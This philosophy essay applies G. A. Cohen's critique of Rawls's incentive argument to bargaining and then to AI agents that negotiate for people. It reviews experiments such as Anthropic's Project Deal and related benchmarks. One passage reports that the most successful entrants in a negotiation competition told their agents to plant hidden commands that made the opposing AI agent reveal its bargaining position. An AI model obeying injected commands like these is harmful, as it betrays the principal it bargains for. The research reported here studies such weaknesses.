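|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor at £50,000 | First | Second | Fails | Passes | Passes |
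| Gardener at £20,000 | Second | Last | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Doctor at £20,000 | Last | First | Passes | Passes | Seems to fail |

No package clearly passes all three tests. Cohen calls this the trilemma argument, and its supporters conclude that egalitarians must sacrifice either freedom or other people's welfare.

Cohen's answer, the "ethical solution", is that Sarah could practise for £20,000 because she believes she ought to. Nobody would be forcing her, so the last package would pass the freedom test too. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, compares her to someone who thinks he should help old ladies across the road and is no less free when one appears at the kerb. Holbo also explains why Cohen is unmoved by talk of self-fulfilment. If Sarah would leave her patients untreated for the sake of gardening, it is odd that another £30,000 would change her mind.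 This is a little unfair to her, since people can care deeply about their work and still give it up for money that would pay for something else they care about.

The tests are also less clear than the table suggests. *Solving Which Trilemma*, an essay on how to interpret them, argues that there may be no trilemma on some readings of its terms. It also argues that both the ethos and incentives have looked more plausible than they should because people have not distinguished different ways of assessing equality and Pareto. The choice of measure can matter a lot, as in Sarah's case. Cohen says that the relevant equality may cover job satisfaction as well as income. Sarah needs about £30,000 extra to give up gardening, so she finds medicine on £50,000 only slightly better than gardening on £20,000. On that measure, most of the £30,000 compensates her for a less enjoyable job. Cohen can reply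 that she would be much better off than most people in either job, but that is a complaint about her general good fortune, not about the extra pay.

### Whether conviction preserves freedom

Thrasher and Hankins (2013), in *When Justice Demands Inequality*, object that Cohen removes the conflict by changing the example. They use "preference" to mean a person's ranking after considering everything, including her duties. In this sense, the ethical solution replaces Sarah's preference with everyone else's. Sarah could answer that the conflict would also disappear if everyone else cared more about freedom, because they would then leave her to her garden. Egalitarians would also have to agree about what equality requires in practice, and Sarah might sincerely believe that she could do more for the poor by teaching.

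However, Cohen does not need to show that the three values can never conflict. He is answering the claim that egalitarians have to sacrifice one of them, and he replies that a society of convinced egalitarians would not have to. Rawls assumes that the members of his well-ordered society are convinced of their principles, so Cohen can fairly ask what such people would choose.

Cohen's acceptance of a prerogative causes him more trouble. Thrasher and Hankins say it could work like a sick day or like a vacation. If it works like a sick day, it excuses Sarah for falling short, but it would still be better if she used it less. If it works like a vacation, she has nothing to regret, and others may even encourage her to take it. Thrasher and Hankins prefer the vacation comparison because it seems wrong to treat people's own projects as a necessary evil. A fully just Sarah might then garden, or ask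 for more than £20,000 to stop, and some inequality would remain even among egalitarians, though they do not say how much. Cohen also accepts some inequality on these grounds, so the disagreement is partly over whether to call it just.

Thrasher and Hankins take another example from Aristophanes' comedy *Ecclesiazusae*, in which the women of Athens take power and extend equality to love. Under their law, a young man may be with the girl he loves only if he first goes to bed with an older woman who wants him. Suppose he comes to believe in the law and obeys it willingly. Thrasher and Hankins argue that something is still wrong, because a belief in equality is the wrong reason for going to bed with anyone. Cohen himself had objected to prostitution because "the wanted thing is yielded for the wrong reason".

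The example shows that an egalitarian ethos should not govern everything, but it is less persuasive about jobs. The older woman wants the young man to desire her, which he cannot do out of duty. Sarah's patients mainly want her to treat them well, which she can do while wishing she were outdoors. Thrasher and Hankins doubt that Cohen can separate love from work without being arbitrary, given his view that justice applies to personal life. But Cohen could ask whether a benefit is still worth having when someone provides it out of duty.

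Lang argues that a duty can restrict people even when they comply willingly, and that the restriction may be a reason to doubt that they have the duty. Cohen replies that if a moral ban on murder restricts our freedom, then some restrictions of this kind are unobjectionable, and if it doesn't, then neither does a moral ban on inequality.

Lang thinks this assumes what Cohen needs to prove. Someone could use the same comparison to defend a ban on sex before marriage, yet the loss of freedom is one of the best reasons for rejecting that ban. It is also not enough that people accept the restriction, since a kidnapped woman who has come to believe that her captors should keep her is still not free. Lang does not equate Cohen's egalitarians with this woman, but the example shows that Sarah's conviction cannot settle whether she has a duty to practise for £20,000, so Cohen needs his other arguments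 to establish that duty.

### Why Cohen would not force her

Lang also considers a version of the objection that relies on Rawls's ranking of the basic liberties above the difference principle. If free choice of occupation is one of those liberties, Sarah can hold out for £50,000 without going against the theory. Lang admits that Rawls tends to leave occupational choice out of his official lists of the liberties, but thinks a charitable reading would include it.

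Cohen answers that the liberty is legal. The law should let Sarah choose, but her choice can still be wrong. He rejects "both Stalinist force and Rawlsian inducement". This seems enough to show that it doesn't follow from Sarah's legal rights that she acts justly.

It does raise the question of why the state should not compel her. Cohen gives four reasons:

- People would hide their talents to avoid conscription.
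- Planners would lack the information to assign jobs well.
- Workers would act from fear of punishment and not from a sense of justice.
- The state would have to pry into what pleases and bores each person in order to control her.

Lang replies that the first two reasons concern people who are not fully just, although Cohen usually assumes that people are fully just. He also thinks Sarah could obey a conscription law because she agreed with it, so compulsion need not destroy her sense of justice. Finally, he finds Cohen inconsistent, because Cohen's answer to the trilemma requires only that Sarah act from conviction, while his answer about Stalinism requires that she also be able to refuse.

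The inconsistency looks fairly easy to repair. Cohen could say that Sarah is free as long as she can refuse, even when she acts from conviction. Lang's question about why her ability to refuse is valuable is harder to answer. Rawls can say that choosing one's work is part of shaping one's own life. If Cohen gives the same answer, he has to explain why this value counts against a law but not against a moral duty. One possible explanation is that a duty leaves Sarah to judge her own case and a law does not.

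### How she would know where to work

Holbo thinks Cohen's example leaves out why doctors are scarce. Sarah obviously should not be trimming roses in wartime, with the wounded dying around her. But suppose it is peacetime, and doctors are scarce because the government has capped their pay at £20,000. Even if Sarah heroically retrains, the shortage will remain. Holbo thinks the government should raise the cap, and Sarah will then become a doctor without having to be a hero.

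A commenter on his post replied that justice could require Sarah to become a doctor even if she could not solve the whole problem. That seems right, because her patients would still be better off. But she would need to know that they needed her more than other people needed whatever else she could do. Another commenter, the political theorist Jacob Levy, complained that Cohen ignores the information in wages. If employers will pay £50,000 for doctors and £20,000 for gardeners, that is some evidence of where more workers would be useful.

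Cohen had an answer in the work of Joseph Carens, who proposed letting wages move as usual and then redistributing most of the income through tax. Sarah could take the £50,000 post, using the salary as a guide to which job to take, but keep little more than she would have had as a gardener. Holbo found it far-fetched that people would behave the same way if they were playing for "monopoly money". Bertram replied that Cohen needs to show only that people with the right ideals could respond to wages in this way, not that actual people would.

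The proposal separates getting a high price from keeping the proceeds. On Carens's scheme, a doctor might have good reason to seek the best-paid post if most of the money went to others. This does not justify all hard bargaining. A salary high enough to attract the doctors a town needs carries useful information. But Maria's brother got $980 for the piano by concealing that she would have sold it for $600, so the price was a misleading guide to the least she would accept.

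### Demands and offers

Sarah's freedom to garden does not give her a right to £50,000, because she can earn that salary only if somebody agrees to pay it. In one version of their argument, Thrasher and Hankins reach the high salary in two steps. First, freedom lets Sarah choose gardening over medicine at £20,000. Then everyone, including Sarah, prefers that she practise medicine for £50,000. Described this way, the extra pay looks like an offer that both sides welcome.

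In *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017), Harrison Frye defended incentives by distinguishing those a person demands from those a community offers without any demand. He argued that the second kind can be compatible with community. Suppose, for example, that a village without a doctor offers Sarah £50,000. She has threatened nobody, and she can truthfully tell a poor patient that she did not ask for the money.

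This defence works only if Sarah did not withhold her labour to draw out the offer. Parents who offer a ransom before the kidnapper names a sum are still not in community with him. It must also have been acceptable for her to keep gardening if the offer had never come, and a defender of Cohen would focus on this second condition. The patient can still ask whether she would have treated him for £20,000. If she would have, the extra £30,000 was a gift rather than an incentive. If not, her unwillingness made the higher salary necessary, whoever mentioned it first, and she must appeal to her prerogative.

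Frye's distinction still has some force, because the villagers have obligations of community too. When one friend gives up a weekend to help the others move house, they may insist on buying her dinner, and it would be unfriendly of them to say that she ought to want nothing. Likewise, the villagers may not want Sarah to lose her garden for them without getting something in return. Under Cohen's interpersonal test, she must justify herself to them, but they also have reason to consider what they are asking of her.

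None of this would protect much hard bargaining. Sarah makes a demand if she would accept £50,000 but holds out for £70,000, or if she waits for an epidemic before naming her price. Maria's brother also makes a demand when he refuses to sell for less than $980. If Tom had opened by offering $950, the brother could have accepted without demanding anything. But skilled negotiators often wait for the other side to speak first, so the order of speaking is a poor guide. It is better to ask what each person did to bring about the offer.

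### Bargaining power and the institutions behind it

A. J. Julius's *Basic Structure and the Value of Equality* (2003) is about the wrong of steering other people's choices for one's own gain. The idea is more plausible as a condition on the terms than as a ban on all such steering. Under that condition, a person who steers someone else for her own benefit should be able to justify the result to him. A ban would rule out trade, since every seller hopes to get a buyer to part with money.

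On this reading, the idea distinguishes between two doctors whom the difference principle might treat alike. One gardens because she loves it. Her choice is bad for patients, but she isn't using it to get anything from them. The other tries to frighten the hospital into raising her pay by announcing that she will take up gardening. Maria's brother used Tom's Saturday deadline to move $180 of the surplus from Tom to Maria, compared with a price of $800. On the same reading, Tom himself can object to this, even if he is richer than Maria and the worst off are unaffected.

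The brother might reply that Tom was also trying to get the best price and would have paid $600 if he could. This reply is reasonable when both sides know they are haggling and have similar alternatives, but weaker when one of them cannot walk away. Lister argues that people may need assurance that others are doing their part. That does not settle the matter either, because Tom is complaining about what the brother did to him, not about how sellers in general behave.

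Buyers and employers have bargaining power too. A commenter on Holbo's post, Zamfir, asked why the reasoning that obliges Sarah to become a doctor would not also oblige her employer to pay her £50,000. Cohen can answer that the extra money would do more good if it went to people poorer than Sarah. But that answer does not excuse a private clinic that knows she needs work, pays her £20,000 and passes the saving to its wealthy owners.

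Joshua Cohen's *Taking People as They Are?* (2001) defends Rawls by arguing that institutions affect people's motives. If schools, labour markets and politics influence what people want and expect, a society with just institutions may produce few people who push for everything they can get. For example, a hospital that publishes fixed salaries gives doctors little to haggle over, and after some years they may find haggling as strange as most shoppers would at a supermarket till.

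G. A. Cohen could accept all of this. In his 2008 book he distinguished what causes a society to be just from what its justice consists in. Good schools may make doctors less greedy, but the doctors' restraint could still be what makes the distribution more just. If the same schools produced greedy doctors, he would say the society was less just, even though its institutions had not changed. Joshua Cohen's reply is therefore stronger as advice on reducing inequality than as a defence of the view that only institutions can be just or unjust.

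It does bring the two philosophers closer in practice. G. A. Cohen wanted people to restrain themselves, but would not accept any available way of enforcing that restraint. If published salaries and a guaranteed minimum income make hard bargaining rarer or less harmful, a government can introduce them without judging anyone's motives. How much hard bargaining would remain is an empirical question, like Scheffler's question about whether people would work as hard without the money.

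## AI systems that bargain for people, and the instructions they are given, 2023 to 2026

Maria could now sell the piano through an AI negotiator instead of her brother. She would give it authority to make binding agreements for her, private information such as her $600 minimum, and a stake in the outcome, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) describes such cases.

Some companies already use AI to bargain. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that in 2022 Walmart began using a platform from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. By 2023 large language models, AI systems that can converse in ordinary language, were negotiating legal contracts with each other. Researchers have since run many experiments on how such agents bargain, mostly in simulations and with little or no money at stake.

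### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran one of the few experiments with real people and real goods. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market held for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

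Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The same people offered the same things in every version, so Anthropic could compare how they did with a strong agent and with a weak one.

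Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so the price differences may be overestimates if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

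The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four versions before revealing which model had represented whom. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku.

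A group of 28 is too small to show that nobody can tell the difference. But these people could compare four outcomes side by side, while an ordinary customer would see only one. She would be worse off than Omar, who at least knew what to ask about Leah's salary, because she may not suspect that there is anything to ask.

### What a weaker agent costs

An earlier simulation measured the effect of unequal agents over a wider range of prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all now old, haggle over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer's agent to get the lowest price and the seller's agent to make the most profit. As a baseline, they had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested, bargain against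 itself. They then replaced one of the two agents with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | Average price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Average price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 2% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 2% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% higher | 6.9% lower |

Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers, but this may be partly because two strong agents, the baseline, settled only about 6 percent below the retail price. A weak buyer therefore had little room to do worse without paying more than retail, while a weak seller could fall all the way to cost. The percentages also understate the effect on a seller's profit. If an item retails for $100 and costs the seller $80, a 6 percent discount leaves a profit of $14, but the 17 percent discount that GPT-3.5 gave on average leaves only $3.

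Zhu and colleagues also tested six versions of one model family, Qwen2.5, and found that the larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for the economic results of its deals. The model bargained naively at first, but it became skilled at persuasion and captured more than twice the surplus of much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4. So even if Tom and Maria both had access to the best general model, a dealer with a specially trained one might still out-bargain either of them.

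### How hard the agents bargain

Models without such training often do not exploit an advantage well. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in simulated sales of cheap goods, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. The better-informed side got less of the surplus, although the study notes that one would expect it to get more. When only the seller was fully informed, the buyer took well over half. The pattern appeared with all five models and was strongest with the two Claude models.

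One possible explanation comes from Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They gave agents information about what the other side wanted from a deal with several terms. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the information early on, but they often used it to please the other side without getting enough in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. When Maria's brother learned of Tom's deadline, he used it to gain $180. These agents would probably have understood the deadline just as well, but might not have profited from it.

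Agents also seem not to use all their bargaining power. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain. In some of its settings, the seller was in a strong position and a standard theory of bargaining predicts that the buyer would get only 13 to 20 percent of the surplus, but buyers got around half.

AI negotiators cannot be assumed to be fair by nature. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) gave models 160 buying and selling tasks and checked whether each agreement was both efficient and reasonably even. An agreement was efficient if the two sides' gains added up to nearly the largest total available. It was even if the product of their shares was at least 0.20, which at full efficiency allows a split as lopsided as 72 to 28. Any price for the piano from about $711 to $889 would count as even, but the brother's $980 would not. Even with such a generous standard,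 only 8.5 percent of a Claude model's agreements and 8.1 percent of GPT-5.4's passed both tests.

The Claude model reached an efficient agreement only 21.2 percent of the time. In most of its deals, at least one side could have gained without the other losing, so most of the failures were not simply cases of one side taking too much. A better agent could therefore help both parties, which a negotiation over the price of a single piano cannot show.

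Developers who want to sell negotiating agents have reason to fix weaknesses that hurt their customers. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget and lease constraints to the other side. The paper notes that developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that none of these aims specifies how to protect a principal's strategic interests. An honest answer that helps the landlord can cost the tenant money.

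Researchers have begun to test for such failures. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) uses examples such as a used-car sale to test whether agents leak secrets, give way on price under pressure or otherwise weaken the principal's position. It also checks that an agent does not refuse everything, including its principal's reasonable requests. It counts only failures towards the principal, so an agent could get a perfect score and still leave the other side with almost none of the surplus.

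### Whether instructions matter

In Project Deal, some people asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one. One participant did not want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler, while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to around a dollar and could have been chance.

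This suggests only that the tough instructions added little to the numbers people had already given. It doesn't quite show that greed has no effect, because a seller who wants more can state a higher asking price, which the experiment treats separately from telling the agent to be tough.

Instructions mattered more in a competition organized by Vaccaro and colleagues, who invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

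Warm agents reached agreement more often, but got less for themselves when they did. Dominant agents got more from the deals they closed, but created less value for the two sides combined. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one term against another, warm agents' extra agreements more than made up for what they conceded.

The agents that took the most value were instructed to insert hidden commands into the conversation that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, a trick that would not work on a human. They then pressed for terms close to the opposing agent's limit. Ratings by the opposing agents put the strategy in the bottom 4 percent for the impression it left. The person who wrote the strategy reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

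A different entry took almost as much without leaving a bad impression, ranking in the 93rd percentile for value taken and the 97th for impression. It told the agent to work out its goals, its walk-away price and what the other side might want before speaking. Part of its success came from finding trades that helped both sides, but the result also means that an opponent's satisfaction is weak evidence that they got a fair share.

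The results of the competition and Project Deal may differ because the competitors spent days refining detailed strategies, while Anthropic's employees stated their wishes in interviews of less than ten minutes. The models were also different. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes varied more when people wrote instructions for their agents than when they bargained for themselves. If that finding holds, delegation does not remove differences between principals and may enlarge them.

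Anthropic compared aggressive instructions with other instructions, and Vaccaro and colleagues studied friendliness, but a friendly agent may still take all it can. Neither experiment tested instructions to split the surplus evenly or to ask for less when the other side was poorer, the kind that would matter most to Cohen.

### Rich and poor principals

The person with the weaker agent is not always the poorer one. Project Deal provides little evidence about poverty because its participants all worked for the same AI company and each had $100. The study by Zhu and colleagues is more relevant because it gave buyers different budgets, but its results are mixed.

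Agents with large budgets bargained less. Although they were told to get the lowest price possible, they tended to accept a price once it was within the budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents paid more than the retail price after telling the seller how much they could spend. A rich buyer might therefore pay more than a poor one for the same car.

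Agents with small budgets sometimes agreed to prices that their users could not afford. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 12 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 percent, while the stronger models mostly stayed below 3 percent. No model exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price. An unaffordable purchase could leave a poor buyer in debt, which is worse than the annoyance of a rich buyer who pays too much for a car. If poor people also use the cheapest models, they face this risk most often.

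*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources may dominate others through better agents. It also argues that agents could reduce other inequalities, especially the power that online platforms now have over their users. For example, a tenant who has always been too afraid to haggle with a landlord might gain a lot from even a mediocre agent.

A person might also do worse because the agent bargaining for her is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) found that human players offered an average of about 3.3 points to opponents labelled human and 2.4 to opponents labelled AI. The gap was somewhat smaller, 3.2 against 2.5, when the experiment presented the AI as a delegate. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people who can afford a human lawyer or broker would have a further advantage.

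These studies measure only how two parties divide a gain. Applying the difference principle requires knowing what happens to prices, wages and jobs when many people and firms bargain through agents. If a retailer's agent gets lower prices from suppliers, poor shoppers might benefit from cheaper food, or the suppliers might cut their workers' pay while the retailer's shareholders keep the savings.

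### What the developers ask of their models

The companies that build the models also publish documents on how the models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct that the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. In the document, Claude's "principals" are those whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it acts. They are Anthropic, "operators", such as businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Claude should also care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, but it does not act on their behalf.

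Under the constitution, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" but should not represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to another AI agent that is courteous in return, but it need not follow that agent's instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent. An agent that followed these rules would not obey the hidden commands that won so much value in the competition.

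Honesty would stop Claude from inventing a rival buyer for Maria's piano. It does not seem to require telling Tom that she would accept $600, since an agent that volunteered this would be doing Tom's bargaining for him. "Considerate" is less clear. It might mean only that Claude should be polite, or that Claude should not use Tom's need for the piano by Saturday to press him for a higher price. The passage does not specify which, or what share of the surplus would be too much to take.

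Anthropic generally ranks being ethical above being helpful, so Claude should not lie to Tom even if a lie would get Maria a better price. This ranking limits how Claude may bargain, but it limits the price itself only if taking nearly the whole surplus is unethical, and Cohen and his critics disagree about that. The constitution also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others, and such a contractor can still charge as much as the client will pay.

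A buyer's protection also depends on how he enters the conversation. If Tom sends his own agent to negotiate with Claude, he is the other party. If he types directly to a Claude agent on a piano dealer's website, he is a user, and therefore a principal, even though the dealer set the agent up to sell to him. The constitution says that Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency, and that operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. It also says that Claude should refuse if an operator wants it to withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests. A strict reading might require the dealer's agent to reveal the lowest price it could accept, though shops do not normally do this and Anthropic probably did not have haggling in mind.

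Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document. The Claude models tended to lose surplus when they knew more than the other side. This could be a result of training them to be considerate, but it could also be a lack of skill. The other companies' models had the same tendency to a lesser degree.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for that company's models. It combines fixed rules with default behaviours that developers or users can change. It describes the risk that a third party might mislead the assistant, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a website. To prevent this, the assistant should follow a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions count. This supports loyalty by protecting a principal from the kind of trick that succeeded in the competition, but it doesn't specify how good a price an agent should seek.

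OpenAI does express a view about distribution when it explains why the Model Spec exists. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it argues for broad access to AI, so that the benefits of AI and control over it do not end up with a few people. Broad access might prevent some of the losses in Project Deal if everyone could use a model as good as Opus. But broad access concerns who has an agent, and Maria and Tom would still need to decide how to divide the $400 even if their agents were equally good.

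## Whether an AI negotiator that maximizes for its principal repeats the inconsistency

Philosophers have debated Cohen's charge since 1991, but a short search found no published work that applies it to AI agents. Michelson (2022), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, comes closest. He cites Cohen in a single sentence, as one of the critics who thought Rawls's focus on major institutions overlooked how individuals behave. He adds that researchers who study fairness in machine learning may inherit the problem when they borrow Rawls's principles. The argument below therefore extends Cohen's, and neither Cohen nor his critics made it.

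### A surgeon's weekend shift

Suppose Ruth, a surgeon, would work an extra weekend shift at a public hospital for as little as £400, and the hospital would pay her up to £1,000. A human agent would get her £650, but her AI negotiator gets £900. She pays 40 percent tax on the fee.

| Who bargains for Ruth | Fee | Amount above her minimum | Ruth keeps after tax | Net cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
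| Nobody: she tells the hospital her minimum | £400 | £0 | £240 | £240 |
| A human agent | £650 | £250 | £390 | £390 |
| An AI negotiator | £900 | £500 | £540 | £540 |

The last two columns match because the public pays the fee and gets the tax back. The AI negotiator gets £250 more than the human agent would. Of this, £100 returns to the public as tax, so the public is £150 worse off per shift, or £7,500 a year over 50 shifts. Suppose also that Ruth is much richer than many of the hospital's patients, and that the hospital would have spent the money on their care.

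Cohen's charge, extended to Ruth, would go like this:

1. Ruth believes that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off.
2. She would work the shift for £400, so the rest of the fee produces no extra surgery.
3. The hospital would have spent the rest on people who are worse off than she is.
4. The hospital pays £900 because of how Ruth chose to bargain, and the choice is still hers when an AI system does the bargaining.
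5. Ruth therefore cannot justify the fee, and in taking it she acts against her own principle.

It is true that the extra money produces no surgery in this shift. Defending the £900 by saying that Ruth would not have come for less is false, just as it is false that Cohen's bluffers would work less after a tax rise. The incentive argument cannot justify any part of the fee above £400, whether the fee is the human agent's £650 or the AI negotiator's £900. The AI negotiator only increases the amount that needs some other defence from £250 to £500.

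An agent can get this much without lying. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* lists confidentiality and candour among an agent's duties to its principal. Confidentiality covers the principal's limit and strategic weaknesses, and candour rules out false factual claims on her behalf. Ruth's agent could respect both by turning down £650, mentioning that the operations are on Saturday, and waiting. Nothing false is said unless someone later claims that the hospital had to pay £900 to get her.

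A defender of Ruth might say that the hospital did have to pay more than £400, because it could not have known that she would accept so little. If it offered every surgeon £400, it might fill very few shifts. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because she knew her minimum and could have told the hospital. The higher fee was possible because the hospital didn't know her minimum, and her agent's job was to keep it from finding out.

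The hospital in the example bargains with each surgeon separately, so Ruth's extra £500 brings in nobody else. That would change if it had to pay all its surgeons the same rate. Suppose it needs 20 surgeons and the last one will not come for less than £900. To recruit him, the hospital would have to pay Ruth £900 too, even though she would have come for £400.

An AI negotiator could also make a bluff true. Suppose Ruth instructs it to refuse anything below £900 and sets it up so that she cannot overrule it before the weekend. The hospital then has to pay at least £900 to fill the shift, although Ruth would have been glad to work it for £400. If the hospital offers £850, the shift goes unfilled.

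Ruth's case differs from all three of Cohen's. High earners in his standard case would rather work less than accept the worse terms, but Ruth would rather accept them. Her agent won't give in, as a bluffer would. And unlike Cohen's managers, who only gave a warning, the agent is making a threat, because Ruth barred it from accepting less only to gain leverage. Yet the lax reading of the difference principle seems to count the £900 as necessary, since the hospital cannot get her for less given what she has chosen. That looks like a reason to distrust the lax reading, since it would let people create a justification for higher pay just by making themselves unable to accept less.

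The remaining way to defend the extra money is to defend the rules under which Ruth got it. Perhaps letting surgeons bargain freely, with whatever agents they like, attracts more people to surgery and helps the government see where it is short of surgeons. If the worst off do better under those rules than under any workable alternative, such as a fixed rate for weekend shifts, then some needlessly high fees may be worth accepting. But this is a claim about recruitment, training and hospital budgets across a whole country, and neither Ruth's shift nor her agent's success in getting £900 is evidence for it.

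### Who affirms the difference principle

The charge of inconsistency applies only to someone who accepts the difference principle and then acts against it. That could be the AI negotiator, Ruth, the company that developed the negotiator, or the society they belong to.

The AI negotiator is the least likely party to repeat the inconsistency. A language model can easily write that inequalities should benefit the worst off, but Rawls's citizens also have a sense of justice, which leads them to act from their principles. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system without any feelings could in principle have a sense of justice. If it also had a conception of the good, it would count as a person in Rawls's political sense. But they do not think that today's agents have these capacities, or that future ones will develop them unless somebody deliberately builds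 them in.

One of their reasons for caution is that Rawls attributes these capacities to people over a complete life, while a single run of a language model may last only a few minutes. This also matters for the charge of inconsistency, because we call Ruth inconsistent by comparing what she says about justice at one time with what she does at another. If one run of a model writes an essay in favour of the difference principle and another run bargains for £900, it is not obvious that anyone has been inconsistent.

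The AI negotiator also has nothing to gain. It passes all the money on to Ruth, whereas Cohen's managers want the money for themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that employers can't motivate AI agents with performance pay, as they do people, unless they first give the agents some notion of self-interest. It adds that when AI agents do badly, the cause is often a lack of competence rather than motivation.

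Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that a later system may have a sense of justice. If such a system accepted the difference principle, it might see Ruth's instruction to get the highest fee as a request to act unjustly, and it could then be inconsistent itself. Until then, only the people around the system can be inconsistent.

If Ruth accepts the difference principle, the charge of inconsistency applies to her as it would to a doctor in Cohen's lectures. But if she has never thought about distributive justice and uses the AI negotiator because a colleague recommended it, the fee doesn't contradict any principle she holds. A patient whose treatment the hospital postponed for lack of money could still ask why she took £900 for work she would have done for £400. Saying that she had never claimed to be an egalitarian would not answer that question.

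The last step of the argument contains both of Cohen's charges, but only the charge of inconsistency depends on what Ruth believes. That charge may apply to few users of AI negotiators outside Rawls's well-ordered society. The demand for justification applies to many more, although Ruth could try to meet it, as Cohen's managers could, by claiming that she owns her labour.

A developer might be inconsistent even if none of its customers were. If a company publicly endorsed the difference principle but sold surgeons an agent that negotiated the highest possible fees from public hospitals, its product would conflict with its stated beliefs. A vaguer commitment, such as OpenAI's argument for broad access to AI, is harder to violate because it does not imply any view about a surgeon's fee.

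A society can also affirm a principle, but for Cohen this requires an egalitarian ethos as well as a government that follows the principle. If a country set its taxes to help the worst off while its professionals all used AI negotiators to get as much as they could from public employers, Cohen would say that only the government was committed to the principle. Many of the professionals might have voted for those taxes, and as principals they would then be working against an aim they had supported as voters.

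### Whose choice makes the hospital pay

Ruth may never have asked for £900. Perhaps she told the AI negotiator only to find her weekend work, and its developer had set it to seek the highest fee by default. The people in Anthropic's Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had a weaker agent, and Ruth might also not know how hard hers was bargaining.

This excuses her for the first shift, but probably not for long. She doesn't know that the hospital would have paid £1,000, but she knows she would have worked for £400 and can see that she was paid £900. If she leaves the setting alone after that, she has chosen it.

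The law similarly does not let principals benefit from an agent's successes and disclaim the rest. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disavow the imprudent ones, other people could never rely on agents. Ruth's case is a moral one and the contract is valid, but it would still be odd for her to keep the money and say that the bargaining had nothing to do with her.

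The developer has a weaker case than Ruth for saying that its responsibility is small. Suppose 1,000 surgeons each use the same AI negotiator for 50 shifts a year, and its default setting raises each fee from £650 to £900. Hospitals pay an extra £12.5 million a year. If one surgeon chose a less aggressive setting, hospitals would save up to £12,500 and might not notice. If most users keep the default, the developer could save hospitals most of the £12.5 million by changing it.

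Cohen needed the example of a band of kidnappers to answer the rich person who says that his own choice makes little difference. The developer cannot say this, because its single decision has a large effect. In this respect it resembles the lone kidnapper, though its conduct is not nearly as bad and most of the money goes to its customers.

A developer could answer that surgeons would move to a competitor with a tougher agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give this worry some support. They describe the choice of an agent's model, instructions, tools and further training as strategic, because an agent's performance depends on which agents other people have deployed. In *Position* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, they modelled that choice as a game and showed that when everyone responds in the way that is best for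 themselves, the result can be collectively harmful. They propose that a mediator help coordinate the choices.

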